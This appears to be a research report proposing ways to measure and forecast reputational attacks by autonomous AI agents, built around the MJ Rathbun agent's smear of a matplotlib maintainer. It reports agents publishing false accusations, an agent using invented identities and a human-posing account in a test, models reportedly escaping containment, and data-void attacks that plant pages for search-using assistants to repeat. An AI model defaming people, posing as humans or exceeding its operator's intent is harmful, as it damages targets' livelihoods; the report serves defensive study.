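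That switch is reasonable for programming, because someone can usually undo a bad change. It works less well for an agent that can publish, because the target's employer may have read a smear before an operator notices and deletes it.

These figures describe people at a keyboard, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator mostly left it to work alone. Mainstream products now make it easy to run agents similarly. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists scheduled, repeating and background work among Claude Code's features, and describes setups in which a person steps in only when something fails.

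A useful measure for reputational attacks would be the longest time an agent could publish without a human reading its output. An hour or two is enough for a researched blog post, but a level 5 campaign takes more than a day. If the number of agents that people leave alone overnight grows much faster than the number they leave alone for an hour, opportunities for sustained campaigns are growing fastest.

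### How many agents can publish?

Counts of installations and accounts give only a rough idea of how much agents act alone. OpenClaw was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers in February, but some people will have tried it once and stopped, while others run several agents on one machine. The Tsinghua researchers estimated that humans produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, but a few people could have posted a lot, so the share of accounts belonging to humans may differ. The agent in AISI's July test had a second account that posed as an ordinary software user, and a count of declared agents would have missed that account.

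Growth in the use of agents is easier to see than the total. In a later study of Claude Code, Anthropic reports that coding agents are now active in more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as they were in late 2025. That share would not rise if more agents joined projects that already have one.

The number of agents can also grow much faster than the number of operators. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents' working time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. The latter is about 46 hours, or 1.9 of the 24-hour agent-days proposed earlier for measuring attack rates. OpenAI's researchers are unusually heavy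 users, but their example shows that exposure can increase elevenfold without new operators.

Most of these agents cannot publish freely. Anthropic had Claude classify about a million actions that agents took through its public interface for developers. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, like sending an email to a customer. These figures are reassuring about the typical agent, but 0.8% of a million is about 8,000 actions. A blog post also might not count as irreversible, because its author can delete it.

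The figures also cover only Anthropic's models, and they count actions rather than agents. An agent that makes 500 routine edits and then publishes one smear would add 500 harmless actions to the sample and only one harmful one. For reputational attacks, a more useful measure would be the share of agents that can post publicly or email strangers, and the share of those that need approval first.

### When will unsupervised agents catch up?

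Developers can't supervise open-weight models running on private computers, but those models lag behind the best commercial ones. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the overall frontier by about four months. AISI found a lag of four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks, but cautioned that this figure does not apply to other abilities.

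That delay can serve as a warning. Researchers can add it to the date when a supervised model first does something worrying, and from the resulting date they should look for the same behaviour among unsupervised agents. The table calculates this date for three results.

| Result in a supervised model | Date | Four months later | Seven months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR adds Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours | 8 May 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 8 December 2026 |
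| Mythos 5 uses several invented identities against a real maintainer | Late July 2026 | Late November 2026 | Late February 2027 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November 2026 | Mid-March 2027 | Mid-June 2027 |

On this estimate, sometime between late November 2026 and late February 2027, open-weight models could become capable of a campaign like the one in July. Anyone tracking reputational attacks should start looking now for unsupervised agents that pose as several people.

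The dates could easily be wrong. Epoch's lag measures general ability, and open-weight models might take longer to match the persistence and deception in the July case. They could also catch up sooner than the dates in the table, because a model may have an ability for months before anyone sees it. METR says significant time can pass between starting a measurement and publishing it.

Even a model several months behind the frontier can handle long tasks. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model four months behind has a little less than half the frontier model's horizon, and one seven months behind has about a quarter. A quarter of a work week is ten hours, which is plenty for an attack like MJ Rathbun's.

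Developers could provide earlier warning by testing models before release and sharing the results. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training one model in July that was still unreleased when METR reported on it on 5 November. If Anthropic had published a test in July of whether that model would coerce people, outsiders would have had over three months' warning before they could use it, on top of the open-weight lag.

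Researchers could prepare the simulated dispute described earlier and run it on every major open-weight model as it comes out. If the first few models can't keep up a campaign with several identities, the dates in the table should move later. If one can, its release date is a natural point for comparing attack counts before and after, though the capability alone would not prove that its agents were attacking anyone.

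### Are people pulling back?

Some companies have slowed down, but so far only briefly. OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour, then released GPT-6.2 Astra around mid-November. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, an OpenAI researcher says that people can use the new model for $20 a month. Mowshowitz complains that "mission creep", where the model goes beyond what the user wanted, is common.

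Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry after the year's hacking incidents. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Anthropic finished training two more unreleased models between August and October. The call had therefore not yet stopped new models from appearing, though those training runs may have started before he made it.

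People didn't use agents less either, at least inside OpenAI. The company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September, according to OpenAI. The top tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day, more than double the September level. Some of the increase may reflect more expensive models. OpenAI also moved more researchers into safety, where documented working time rose 77% between January and September.

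Limits on permissions would affect reputational attacks more directly than pauses in training. A pause delays new models but leaves existing agents running. A rule that a human must approve every public post immediately reduces the number of agents that can publish unchecked, if operators follow it. Matplotlib has a similar rule on a small scale, requiring a human to take responsibility for new code, but it didn't stop MJ Rathbun from posting on its own blog. People also tend to switch approval off once they are used to an agent, as they have with Claude Code. A fall in the share of agents that can publish unchecked is therefore stronger evidence that agents are being given less autonomy than a default setting that requires approval.

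### When does autonomy become informative?

Agents are almost as likely to be given more autonomy if attacks are self-limiting as if they are escalating, because agents are useful whether or not they attack people. Suppose a fourfold rise in the number of agents able to publish has a probability of 0.8 if attacks are escalating and 0.7 if they are self-limiting. Someone who gave escalation a 50% chance before seeing that rise would give it only about 53% afterwards.

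The rise becomes much more informative when we also know how many attacks there were. This invented example starts from the rate used earlier, with 100,000 agents making 10 attacks a year:

| | First year | Second year, if the rate holds | Second year, if the rate falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents able to publish | 100,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Attacks | 10 | 40 | 8 |
| Attacks per million agent-days | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

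Agents became equally common in both versions of the second year, but only one has more attacks. If a steady or rising rate has a probability of 0.6 under escalation and 0.2 under self-limitation, someone who gave escalation a 50% chance should raise that to 75% after seeing such a rate. This evidence isn't conclusive, because attacks could still become less successful or less damaging.

A fall in the number of agents able to publish would be stronger evidence than a rise, because a fall would be unexpected during escalation. It would also reduce harm unless each remaining agent attacked more often or did more damage. Analysts would still need to check that people hadn't moved their agents to private computers where nobody counts them.

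The attack rate can also rise without any model becoming more aggressive. Suppose agents that can publish unchecked make one attack per million agent-days, and those that need approval make 0.1. If the unchecked share grows from 20% to 40%, the average rate rises from 0.28 to 0.46, an increase of 64%, even though the rate within each group is unchanged. Someone looking only at the average might blame the newest models and ask developers for better training, when the rise came from operators who had stopped checking. The count of attacks per agent-day should therefore separate the two groups. It should also separate agents on developers' servers from those running open-weight models, since developers can tighten permissions only for the former.

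## Do false accusations survive checking, and are operators found?

Once an agent publishes an accusation, the target depends on other people to check it and find the operator. Shambaugh thinks his quick reply has so far kept MJ Rathbun's attack from doing him lasting damage, but nobody has publicly identified the operator.

Several people and institutions can stop a false accusation from doing harm. The table gives a success rate for each. These measures are this report's own proposals.

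| Who can stop it | Success rate to measure |
|---|---|
| The target | Share of readers who reject a false claim after seeing the reply |
| The platform | Share of false posts corrected or removed within a week |
| Readers | Share who reject a false claim after 15 minutes of checking |
| Journalists | Share of outlets covering the accusation that don't repeat it as fact |
| Search engines and AI assistants | Share of answers about the target that omit or reject the claim after 30 days |
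| Employers and customers | Share who decide as they would have without the accusation |
| Courts | Share of false accusations that lead to an order against the operator within a year |

An accusation can do harm without passing all of these checks. A private email to an employer never reaches a moderator or a journalist, and someone can still lose a job over a post that most people reject. If 20 employers look someone up and each independently has a 5% chance of believing a false accusation, the chance that at least one believes it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

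### Did readers believe MJ Rathbun?

Shambaugh's estimate that about a quarter of the comments sided with the agent is informal. It is based only on comments he came across, and he didn't say how many he had read or on which sites. Commenters may also differ from readers who don't comment, and one person can comment many times.

Someone could also side with the agent because they think matplotlib should have accepted the code, without believing that Shambaugh was insecure or protecting his territory. A reader who commented on Shambaugh's second post criticised his decision without repeating any of the agent's invented claims, arguing that he could have avoided the whole drama by rejecting the code because of its performance rather than because of who had submitted it.

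Support for the agent generally appeared where people had linked directly to its blog. Perhaps readers changed their minds once they saw Shambaugh's side. But people who already disliked matplotlib's policy may have been more likely to share the agent's post, in which case those discussions had a more sympathetic audience from the start.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomly giving readers either the agent's post alone or the post with Shambaugh's reply. If 25% of the first group and 15% of the second sided with the agent, about 197 readers in each group would be enough to detect the difference under the same conventions as before. The researchers should ask about each claim separately, since some were true.

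The same method would work for later attacks, once researchers had established which claims were false. Readers would get 15 minutes to check the accusation, as in the test of fictional accusations proposed earlier. The researchers would need readers who had never heard of the case. They would also need the target's consent, because the experiment would show the accusation to more people.

### What does it cost to answer?

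MJ Rathbun's operator says they typed only a few words at a time, while Shambaugh spent hours on his first reply and later wrote three more posts. Weiss adds that he lost a great deal of privacy by coming forward. For someone who is not a public figure, answering an accusation can therefore cause some of the harm the accusation was meant to cause.

Shambaugh blames the "bullshit asymmetry principle", the observation that refuting nonsense takes far more effort than producing it. Suppose 100 agents each publish one accusation a week and each target needs four hours to answer. Answering them all would take 400 hours a week, full-time work for ten people, while the operator might spend a few minutes.

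AI could also make checking easier. Goodman (2026), a law professor at Rutgers, suggests that agents working for ordinary users could help them fact-check at scale. In minutes, an agent could have compared many of MJ Rathbun's claims with the public record of Shambaugh's work. It could do much less to check a claim about what he had said privately to a colleague. Analysts could track how many minutes a careful stranger needs to reach the right verdict with the tools available that year, and report public and private matters separately.

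### Would it help to know that a machine wrote it?

MJ Rathbun openly described itself as an agent, and some readers still took its side. Knowing that software wrote an accusation doesn't show whether the accusation is true, but it may help get a post taken down. A law firm's guide on Mondaq claims that giving platforms technical evidence of AI authorship can make removal much faster, though it gives no figures.

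Platforms that relied on such evidence would also remove some honest complaints. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 accusations, and a detection tool catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the ones people wrote. It would flag 90 AI-written accusations and 45 human ones, so a third of the flagged posts would be from people. If AI wrote half of the accusations, the same tool would flag 450 AI-written accusations and 25 human ones, so about 5% of the flagged posts would be from people.

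These error rates are invented, but any detector that produces both false positives and false negatives is least trustworthy when machine-written accusations are rare. People also use AI to polish true complaints, so even a perfect detector would flag some honest accusers.

### Was the Ars Technica retraction a success?

Ars Technica's checks failed before publication but worked fairly well afterwards. The article with the invented quotations came out on the afternoon of Friday 13 February, and 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the site took it down later that day. Benj Edwards, one of the article's two writers, said he had been ill and rushing to finish, and had accidentally used ChatGPT's paraphrase of Shambaugh's blog as a quotation.

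Two days after publication, Ars Technica admitted in its *Editor's Note* (2026) that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations, called this "a serious failure of our standards", and apologised to Shambaugh.

Shambaugh considers this an example of the system working. Ars Technica has a reputation to protect, its writers use their names, and people who knew whom to blame left more than 1,300 comments under its statement. MJ Rathbun had no comparable reason to take its attack down.

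The error was also unusually easy to catch, because Shambaugh knew what he had written and anyone could compare the quotations with his blog. And the invented quotations didn't accuse him of anything. Ars Technica's response therefore shows that a publication with something to lose can correct a clear mistake quickly, but it's weak evidence about how journalists would handle a plausible accusation against someone who stays silent.

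Some readers took Ars Technica's notice that it had withdrawn the story to mean that Shambaugh's account of the attack was wrong, so he asked the site to restore the full text and say exactly why it had withdrawn it. Measurements of corrections should therefore include whether readers can tell which claim was false. They should also record the time to removal and the time to explanation separately. In this case, removal took a few hours and explanation took two days.

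404 Media was more careful. Its reporter wrote to Shambaugh and to an address that seemed to belong to the agent, heard from neither, and told readers there was no way to know whether MJ Rathbun was really acting by itself. The article still quoted part of the attack, because the story would have been hard to explain without it. A count of outlets that repeat an accusation should separate those that report it from those that endorse it.

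### How long does a false post stay up?

Targets don't always want a false post removed. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, so that a public record of the attack would survive. A false post with a prominent correction may be better for the target than a deleted post and a lasting rumour, so the measure should count both removals and prominent corrections.

The average time to removal would be misleading, because it leaves out posts that never come down. If hosts remove four out of ten false posts after one day and leave the other six up for good, the average is one day. A better measure is the share of posts that remain uncorrected after one day, seven days and 30 days, which in this example would be 60% at both seven and 30 days.

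Analysts should also separately measure how long the target is exposed, counting from when the post appears, and how quickly the host responds, counting from when someone complains. If targets take longer to notice attacks, exposure time will rise even if hosts are no slower.

### Do AI assistants repeat the accusation?

An AI assistant can spread an accusation long after people have stopped reading the original post, and a single web page can be enough to get a claim repeated. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, a BBC article from February 2026, the journalist Thomas Germain describes getting both tools to call him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists by publishing a page on his own website that said so. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for that topic, which made it easy to dominate.

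Researchers call such a gap a data void, meaning a subject with little or no reliable information online. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested 56 data voids by publishing one page for each and then asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about it. The planted material appeared in 31% of the answers overall, and in 42.3% when the page was on an established site or on a new site that the researchers had submitted to search engines.

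If the researchers ran equal numbers of tests at each of their three visibility levels, new sites that relied on search engines to find them succeeded only about 8% of the time. A blog an agent had just set up would belong in that group.

Guerra and colleagues counted an answer as a success for the attacker even if it only listed a link or included a warning. Assistants used or cited the planted material in 29.6% of answers and flagged it in 26.8% of those, so roughly 22% of all answers contained or cited it without a warning. Sceptical questions helped slightly, but the researchers found no evidence that the user's tone or choice of assistant made a large difference.

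Neither experiment tested accusations against real people, but the names of many private individuals are probably data voids too. For most volunteer programmers, a search for their name and "misconduct" would find nothing relevant, so a single page could supply most of the answer.

The target can supply the missing information by publishing a reply, provided that AI assistants can read it. Shambaugh's blog blocks AI scrapers, so an assistant could read the agent's accusation without his answer. Targets who want to limit what AI companies collect about them may have to give up some of that privacy to defend themselves.

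Users are unlikely to catch the problem themselves. Engadget's *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* cites studies suggesting that only 1% of users click the source links after reading one of Google's AI summaries. It also cites an analysis in which the linked sources did not support 56% of correct answers, so even users who click would often have trouble checking an answer.

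### How long do the false answers last?

Publicity seems to help assistants correct false claims. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) discusses Germain's stunt, and an anonymous reader posted an answer there from Grok, xAI's chatbot. The answer, generated by 25 February, described the page as a deliberate fake and included the claim that other assistants had picked up the story within about 24 hours. This is one secondhand answer from one chatbot, but it suggests that an assistant can absorb a correction within weeks if a major broadcaster exposes the fake, which won't happen for most targets.

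A formal complaint may not stop an AI system from repeating an accusation. Two Munich publishers sued Google because its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, linked them to scams. PPC Land, citing the court record, reports that a search on 26 January 2026 returned an answer describing the alleged fraud. A search on 10 February returned much the same answer, after the companies had sent Google a formal legal warning.

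This report proposes testing whether assistants still repeat false claims after 30 days. Researchers would invent 40 people, publish a harmless false claim about each, and publish a reply from half of them two days later. They would ask each assistant the same neutral question after one, seven and 30 days, and record whether it stated the claim as fact, stated it with a warning, rejected it or left it out. Comparing the two halves would show whether replying makes assistants less likely to repeat the claim. The researchers would then take the pages down and check how long assistants kept repeating the claims.

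Repeating the questions matters because some assistants take longer than others to cite new material. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with an invented concept, services took anywhere from 24 hours to more than five days to cite it, so a test on the second day alone would have missed some of them.

Researchers should also distinguish an assistant that never finds the accusation from one that finds it but doesn't accept it. If the assistant never found it, a change in search rankings could bring the accusation back. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) assumes that the search has already returned the attacker's page, so it tests only whether the assistant accepts the accusation.

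### What do employers and customers do?

Some people act on a false claim before anyone corrects it. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac says he learned in December 2025 that Google's AI Overview had called him a convicted sex offender. He found out when the Sipekne'katik First Nation confronted him with the claim and cancelled his concert. The First Nation later apologised publicly. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*, he is suing Google for at least $1.5 million.

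Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, noticed a run of cancelled contracts in late 2024. PPC Land reports that, according to the company's lawsuit against Google, former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that the state had sued Wolf River over deceptive sales practices, which it had never done.

Neither case was a reputational attack, since Google's software apparently made the mistakes without any purpose. Both accounts come from lawsuits. But they show how a false claim can do harm without persuading the general public. In both cases, the target learned of the false claim because somebody told them, which a rejected job applicant can't count on.

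Researchers could adapt the shortlisting test proposed earlier by recruiting people who hire for a living and telling them only afterwards that the applicants were fictional. Half would be able to find a false accusation through an AI assistant, and the other half would see the same application without the accusation. The difference in how often the two groups shortlist the applicant would directly measure how much the accusation hurts the applicant's chances.

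### Can the target go to court?

Most of the early lawsuits concern companies whose AI made false statements on its own, not operators whose agents attacked someone. Their results so far are mixed.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely accused the American radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Goldman (2025) notes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the journalist knew the claim was suspect. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the accusation had not survived checking. Tedone (2026) sets out the court's three grounds: a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he could not show any recoverable damage.

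Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has got further with his suit against Google, whose AI allegedly invented a criminal record for him and accusations of sexual assault against him. A Delaware judge refused to dismiss the suit on 24 July 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026). She noted that Delaware law does not require proof that anyone believed the statements. His claims only had to be conceivable at this stage, so she did not decide whether Google had defamed him.

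Starbuck's evidence included a statement generated by Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he couldn't call the AI unreliable and then rely on its output. The judge allowed the figure for now because the AI might have tracked its users. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) calls a related theory in the case "sensational" because it would use the AI's statements to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew a claim was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. A company's logs might show how many people received a false accusation, which outsiders can't measure.

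A Munich court went further on 28 May 2026. It held Google directly liable for the false summaries about the two publishers and ordered it to stop, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this because the summary was a self-contained statement, Connor reports for the German broadcaster DW. Google said it would appeal.

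If the ruling stands, search companies in Germany will have a strong reason to remove false accusations from their summaries. But in this case Google's AI had mixed up information about different companies and added claims its sources didn't contain, and a court might treat a faithful summary of an attacking agent's blog post differently. The injunction also came four months after the January search, and an employer or customer could have acted on the false claims long before then.

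An agent's operator could be liable too. In *When AI Speaks For Itself*, Reingold (2026) applies Canadian defamation law to the MJ Rathbun case. The target would have to show that the words referred to them, reached someone else, and would lower their reputation in a reasonable person's eyes, but not that the operator was careless or meant harm. Reingold thinks courts might hold operators responsible for giving an agent goals that make defamation more likely, or for leaving out safeguards.

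That would give the operator of a combative agent a reason to supervise it. But a claimant must find someone to sue, and an accurate but embarrassing post may not be defamatory. In England, as Tedone explains, a claimant must also show serious harm, which is difficult if the only person who saw the accusation didn't believe it. Court orders against operators are therefore a slow and incomplete measure of how often attacks succeed.

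### Has anyone found the operator?

MJ Rathbun's operator stayed hidden for about six days after the attack, then came forward anonymously. Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and background but chose not to publish them because he didn't want a witch hunt.

The operator knew about the angry reaction and still left the agent running, so a faster way to contact them would not have been enough to stop it. They might have stopped it if their name had been public or they had faced the prospect of a lawsuit.

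Identifying an operator can mean that someone claims to own the agent, proves that they control its accounts, or reveals their legal name. Shambaugh suggested that claimants prove control by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would rule out most impostors, but it wouldn't reveal who the person is or what they told the agent to do.

This report proposes counting an operator as identified if the target or a court can learn their legal name within 30 days of the attack. MJ Rathbun's operator would not count, even though they evidently controlled the agent. Companies and institutes that report incidents from their own tests should go in a separate column. Their names are known from the start, so including them would raise the share of identified operators without showing that anyone can trace a stranger's agent.

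Estimates of the share of operators that targets can identify will remain imprecise for a long time. If targets could identify three of the first ten operators, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%.

### Would disclosure rules help?

Disclosing that an account belongs to an AI is easier than disclosing who runs it. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires agents that interact with people to disclose that they are AI, according to Forkast, and also includes watermarking duties. In April, while the EU was negotiating a delay to other parts of the Act, Agent Liability (2026), which tracks the Act's rules, listed Article 50 among the duties that would stay mandatory whether or not the delay was agreed.

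Such a label would have changed little in February, because MJ Rathbun already said it was an agent. It would matter more for accounts that pose as people, as one did in AISI's test. But an agent that creates such an account to deceive someone is unlikely to label it, and the operator may not know the account exists.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a draft American bill published for discussion on 29 June 2026, would let users of very large platforms choose an AI agent provider vetted by independent bodies. Paubox reports that providers would have to link each agent to the identity of its human operator. It's hard to see how that requirement would reach someone who runs free software on their own computer and signs their agent up for accounts as if it were a person.

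Shambaugh wants broader rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, hold operators liable, and require platforms to enforce all this. Platforms are the most practical place to start, since even an agent on a private computer needs an account somewhere to reach an audience. They could keep operators' names confidential and release them only to a court, which would protect people with good reasons to stay anonymous. They would still need a way to tell which accounts belong to agents.

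Voluntary registration would mostly attract careful operators. A platform could then report that it knew who ran 95% of its registered agents, even if most attacks came from unregistered ones. The indicator should therefore be the share of all known attacks whose operator was identified, including attacks from accounts that pretended to be human.

### Which changes would be informative?

The table shows how the four main measures should change under each trajectory.

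| Measure | If attacks are self-limiting | If attacks are escalating |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that readers believe after 15 minutes | Fall | Stay level or rise |
| False posts uncorrected after seven days | Become a smaller share | Become a larger share as targets and hosts fall behind |
| AI answers that state the claim as fact after 30 days | Fall, even for obscure people | Stay common for obscure people |
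| Attacks with an identified operator | Become a larger share, including attacks from undeclared agents | Stay rare, or rise only for declared agents |

The AI answers would probably provide the earliest evidence, because researchers can test them every month without waiting for anyone to be attacked. The share of operators identified will take longest to measure, since it depends on real cases.

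An assistant could do well on the 30-day test by refusing to say anything bad about private individuals. That would protect people from false accusations, but it would also hide accurate reports of wrongdoing. The test should therefore include some well-supported true claims. If an assistant drops these as often as false ones, it has become more cautious but no better at checking.

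## Which observations would falsify each trajectory?

Most forecasts about attacks by AI agents can't be proven wrong, because they give no date or amount. In March 2026, Reingold wrote that AI defamation cases "may soon commence in Canada". Even if none has started by 2030, that sentence won't be false. Matias expects harassment by agents to become more common, which could be wrong, but nobody counts the incidents, so there is no way to check. A useful forecast has to rule out something people could observe by a certain date.

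### The closest published framework

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn about groups of AI agents that keep the same identities over time, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's responses with little human oversight. One harm they describe is thousands of AI personas harassing politicians, journalists, academics and whistleblowers in a way that looks like spontaneous criticism.

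Under one set of proposals, platforms would run detectors for suspicious coordination between accounts, and developers would submit their models to standard persuasion tests. An "AI Influence Observatory", a network of academic groups, charities and international bodies, would publish verified incident reports. The persuasion tests would help measure how well attacks succeed, and the observatory could count them. The coordination detectors would miss an agent like MJ Rathbun, which used one name and one blog.

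The main text sets no level or date at which the threat would count as growing or fading. It calls its predictions conditional because the harms are more likely where platforms reward coordinated messages from unclear sources. That is reasonable, but if the harms never appear, someone can always say the conditions weren't met.

Schroeder and colleagues give a good reason not to judge attacks by their volume. During Russia's 2016 influence campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They also point out that harassment can succeed by driving its target out of public life, perhaps before anyone realizes that AI was behind it. A target's resignation should therefore count as a decision the attack forced, even if no reader believed the accusation.

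### Tests with dates

The thresholds in the table are this report's own proposals. They assume that a team starts counting attacks on 1 January 2027, using the rules and constant search effort described earlier.

| Indicator | Present value | Counts against escalation | Counts against self-limitation | Decides nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed attacks | Rate not measured; one probable and one doubtful case since February 2026 | Agents able to publish quadruple between the first half of 2027 and the second half of 2028, while attacks rise by no more than half | Attacks per agent-day at least double from the first half of 2027 to the second, and again in the first half of 2028 | More news reports; more agents, without a count of attacks |
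| False accusations that readers believe after 15 minutes of checking | Not measured | The share falls by at least 10 percentage points over two model generations | The share rises by at least 10 points over two generations | A change among readers who had no time to check |
| Severe damage | No known job loss or forced decision; the worst probable attack was at level 2 | No confirmed attack at level 3 or above in the year after open-weight models match the best models of mid-2026 | Three independent confirmed cases within a year in which an undirected agent's false claim cost someone a job or forced a decision | One severe case; an elaborate attack in a security test |

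Two successive doublings would be hard to explain as a single burst of copying, and they would quadruple the attack rate within a year. Even if the number of agents didn't grow, the success rate or the damage per attack would then have to fall by 75% to keep total harm constant. Comparing the first half-year with the third needs only about 16 incidents, because a quadrupling is much easier to detect than a doubling. Any conclusion should wait until the end of September 2028, since the false police tip in Philadelphia took almost three months to become public.

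The test against escalation uses a fourfold increase in agents for the same reason. Suppose the team finds 10 attacks in the first period and 15 in the second. If each agent were as likely to attack as before, the second period would have about 40 attacks, and its share of the total would be this low less than 2% of the time. With one attack in each period, that probability rises to 36%, so the result would be almost no evidence against escalation. If public cases keep appearing at one or two a year and a systematic search finds no more, neither frequency test will be conclusive by 2028.

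For the checking test, a generation has passed when at least two leading developers have released models with a new whole version number, as OpenAI did when it went from GPT-5 to GPT-6. That took about a year, so two more generations would take until roughly the end of 2028. With 1,000 readers per model, chance alone would rarely move the difference between two models by more than about four percentage points, which is clearly less than a change of ten. If 30% of readers believe false accusations now, a ten-point change would also mean that a third more or a third fewer people believe them.

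Three severe cases in one year are unlikely to be bad luck. If such cases happened once every two years on average, the chance of three or more in a given year would be about 1.4%. The cases must involve different operators and targets, and the logs should show no sign that one agent copied another. Someone with direct knowledge, such as the employer, must also confirm that the accusation was the reason for the harm. A court judgment shouldn't be necessary, since it could come years too late.

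Crossing that threshold would rule out the kind of self-limitation in which agents produce only crude posts that readers ignore. The attacks could still be self-limiting, because harm could level off at, say, three lost jobs a year.

The severity test against escalation covers the year after open-weight models catch up. If the attacks are escalating because nobody can supervise these models, more serious ones should appear in that year. The estimated lag of four to seven months means the year would start by late February 2027 and end by late February 2028. But the year should start only once an open-weight model can run a campaign with several identities in the simulated dispute proposed earlier. If none can by the end of 2027, the test is void. Even a year without a severe case would be limited evidence against escalation, because a search that would find three a year on average would still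 find none in about 5% of years.

Some dramatic events belong in the last column of the table. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped containment and hacked other companies. These incidents are serious, but they provide little evidence about how often agents attack people's reputations. The number of people an incident allegedly harmed isn't a useful measure either. The AI Incident Database lists matplotlib's users and GitHub's users among those harmed in the MJ Rathbun case, so counting them would make a single blog post look like an attack on millions of people.

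### A mixed case

The results will probably conflict, so we need a rule for combining them before they arrive. We propose treating a trajectory as falsified if two rows of the table and the estimate of total harm count against it, and no row counts against the other trajectory. Each row counts only once, however many signals point the same way.

The last condition prevents escalation from being ruled out while total harm is rising. Suppose the number of agents and the number of attacks both quadruple, readers become a third less likely to believe false accusations, and severity stays the same. Two rows would count against escalation, but total harm would be about 2.7 times as high (4 × ⅔).

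In a hypothetical case, confirmed attacks rise from 30 in the first half of 2027 to 60 in the second half of 2028. The number of agents also doubles, so the rate per agent-day doesn't change. The share of readers who believe a false accusation after checking it falls from 30% to 15%. One of the 60 is a severe attack that uses invented witnesses and causes a man to lose his job.

The first row is inconclusive because the attack rate didn't rise and the number of agents didn't quadruple. The second row counts against escalation. The third is inconclusive because one severe case is too few to count against self-limitation and too many to count against escalation. Only one row counts against either trajectory, so neither has been falsified.

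The severe case needs its own row because it can dominate the harm estimate. About nine ordinary attacks succeed in each period. If each target loses five working days, the total is 45 days in both periods. If the man who was fired loses 200 days, the second total rises to 245, so his case alone determines whether harm stayed level or grew fivefold. One such case in six months is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from one every 20 years to 11 a year, so the team should publish the total with and without that case.

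Averages would also hide this case. Most attacks fail in both periods, so the median attack does its target no harm, and reporting only the median would show no change. The team should therefore describe the worst few cases individually every year.

Likelihood ratios can also turn the same evidence into a probability. The first two pairs of probabilities below are illustrative. The third assumes that 2% of attacks are severe under escalation and 1% under self-limitation.

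| Evidence | Probability if escalating | Probability if self-limiting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks double | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Success halves | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| At least one of 60 attacks is severe | 0.70 | 0.45 | 1.55 |
| **All three** | | | **1.03** |

Someone who started at 50% would end at 51%.

The third line of the table should use the probability of a severe case among the 60 attacks that actually happened, because the first line already accounts for the increase in attacks. Using the 30 attacks expected under a self-limiting trajectory, with a 26% chance that at least one was severe, would count that increase twice. It would raise the third ratio from 1.55 to 2.7 and put the probability of escalation at 64%. The growth in agents doesn't get its own line either, since it may be why the attacks doubled, and neither does the press coverage of the firing.

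### Scoring "another generation or two"

Whether Shambaugh's prediction about the social order is already due depends on what a generation is.

| Definition of a generation | Generations since February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Any new leading model from a major developer | At least four: Claude Mythos, Muse Spark, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
| A new whole number from at least two developers | One |
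| The same growth in time horizon as from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | About 0.3 |

The loosest definition is unfair to him because the forecast would have come due within eight weeks, as Willison was already writing about Claude Mythos and Meta's Muse Spark by 8 April. The strictest is probably too generous, because METR's time horizon grew about fiftyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5 but only a little more than threefold between February and November 2026, from about 12 hours to roughly a work week. Both 2026 figures are imprecise. Whole version numbers are a crude measure of progress, but anyone can check them. By that definition, one generation had passed by late September, when both OpenAI and Anthropic had moved to a new whole number.

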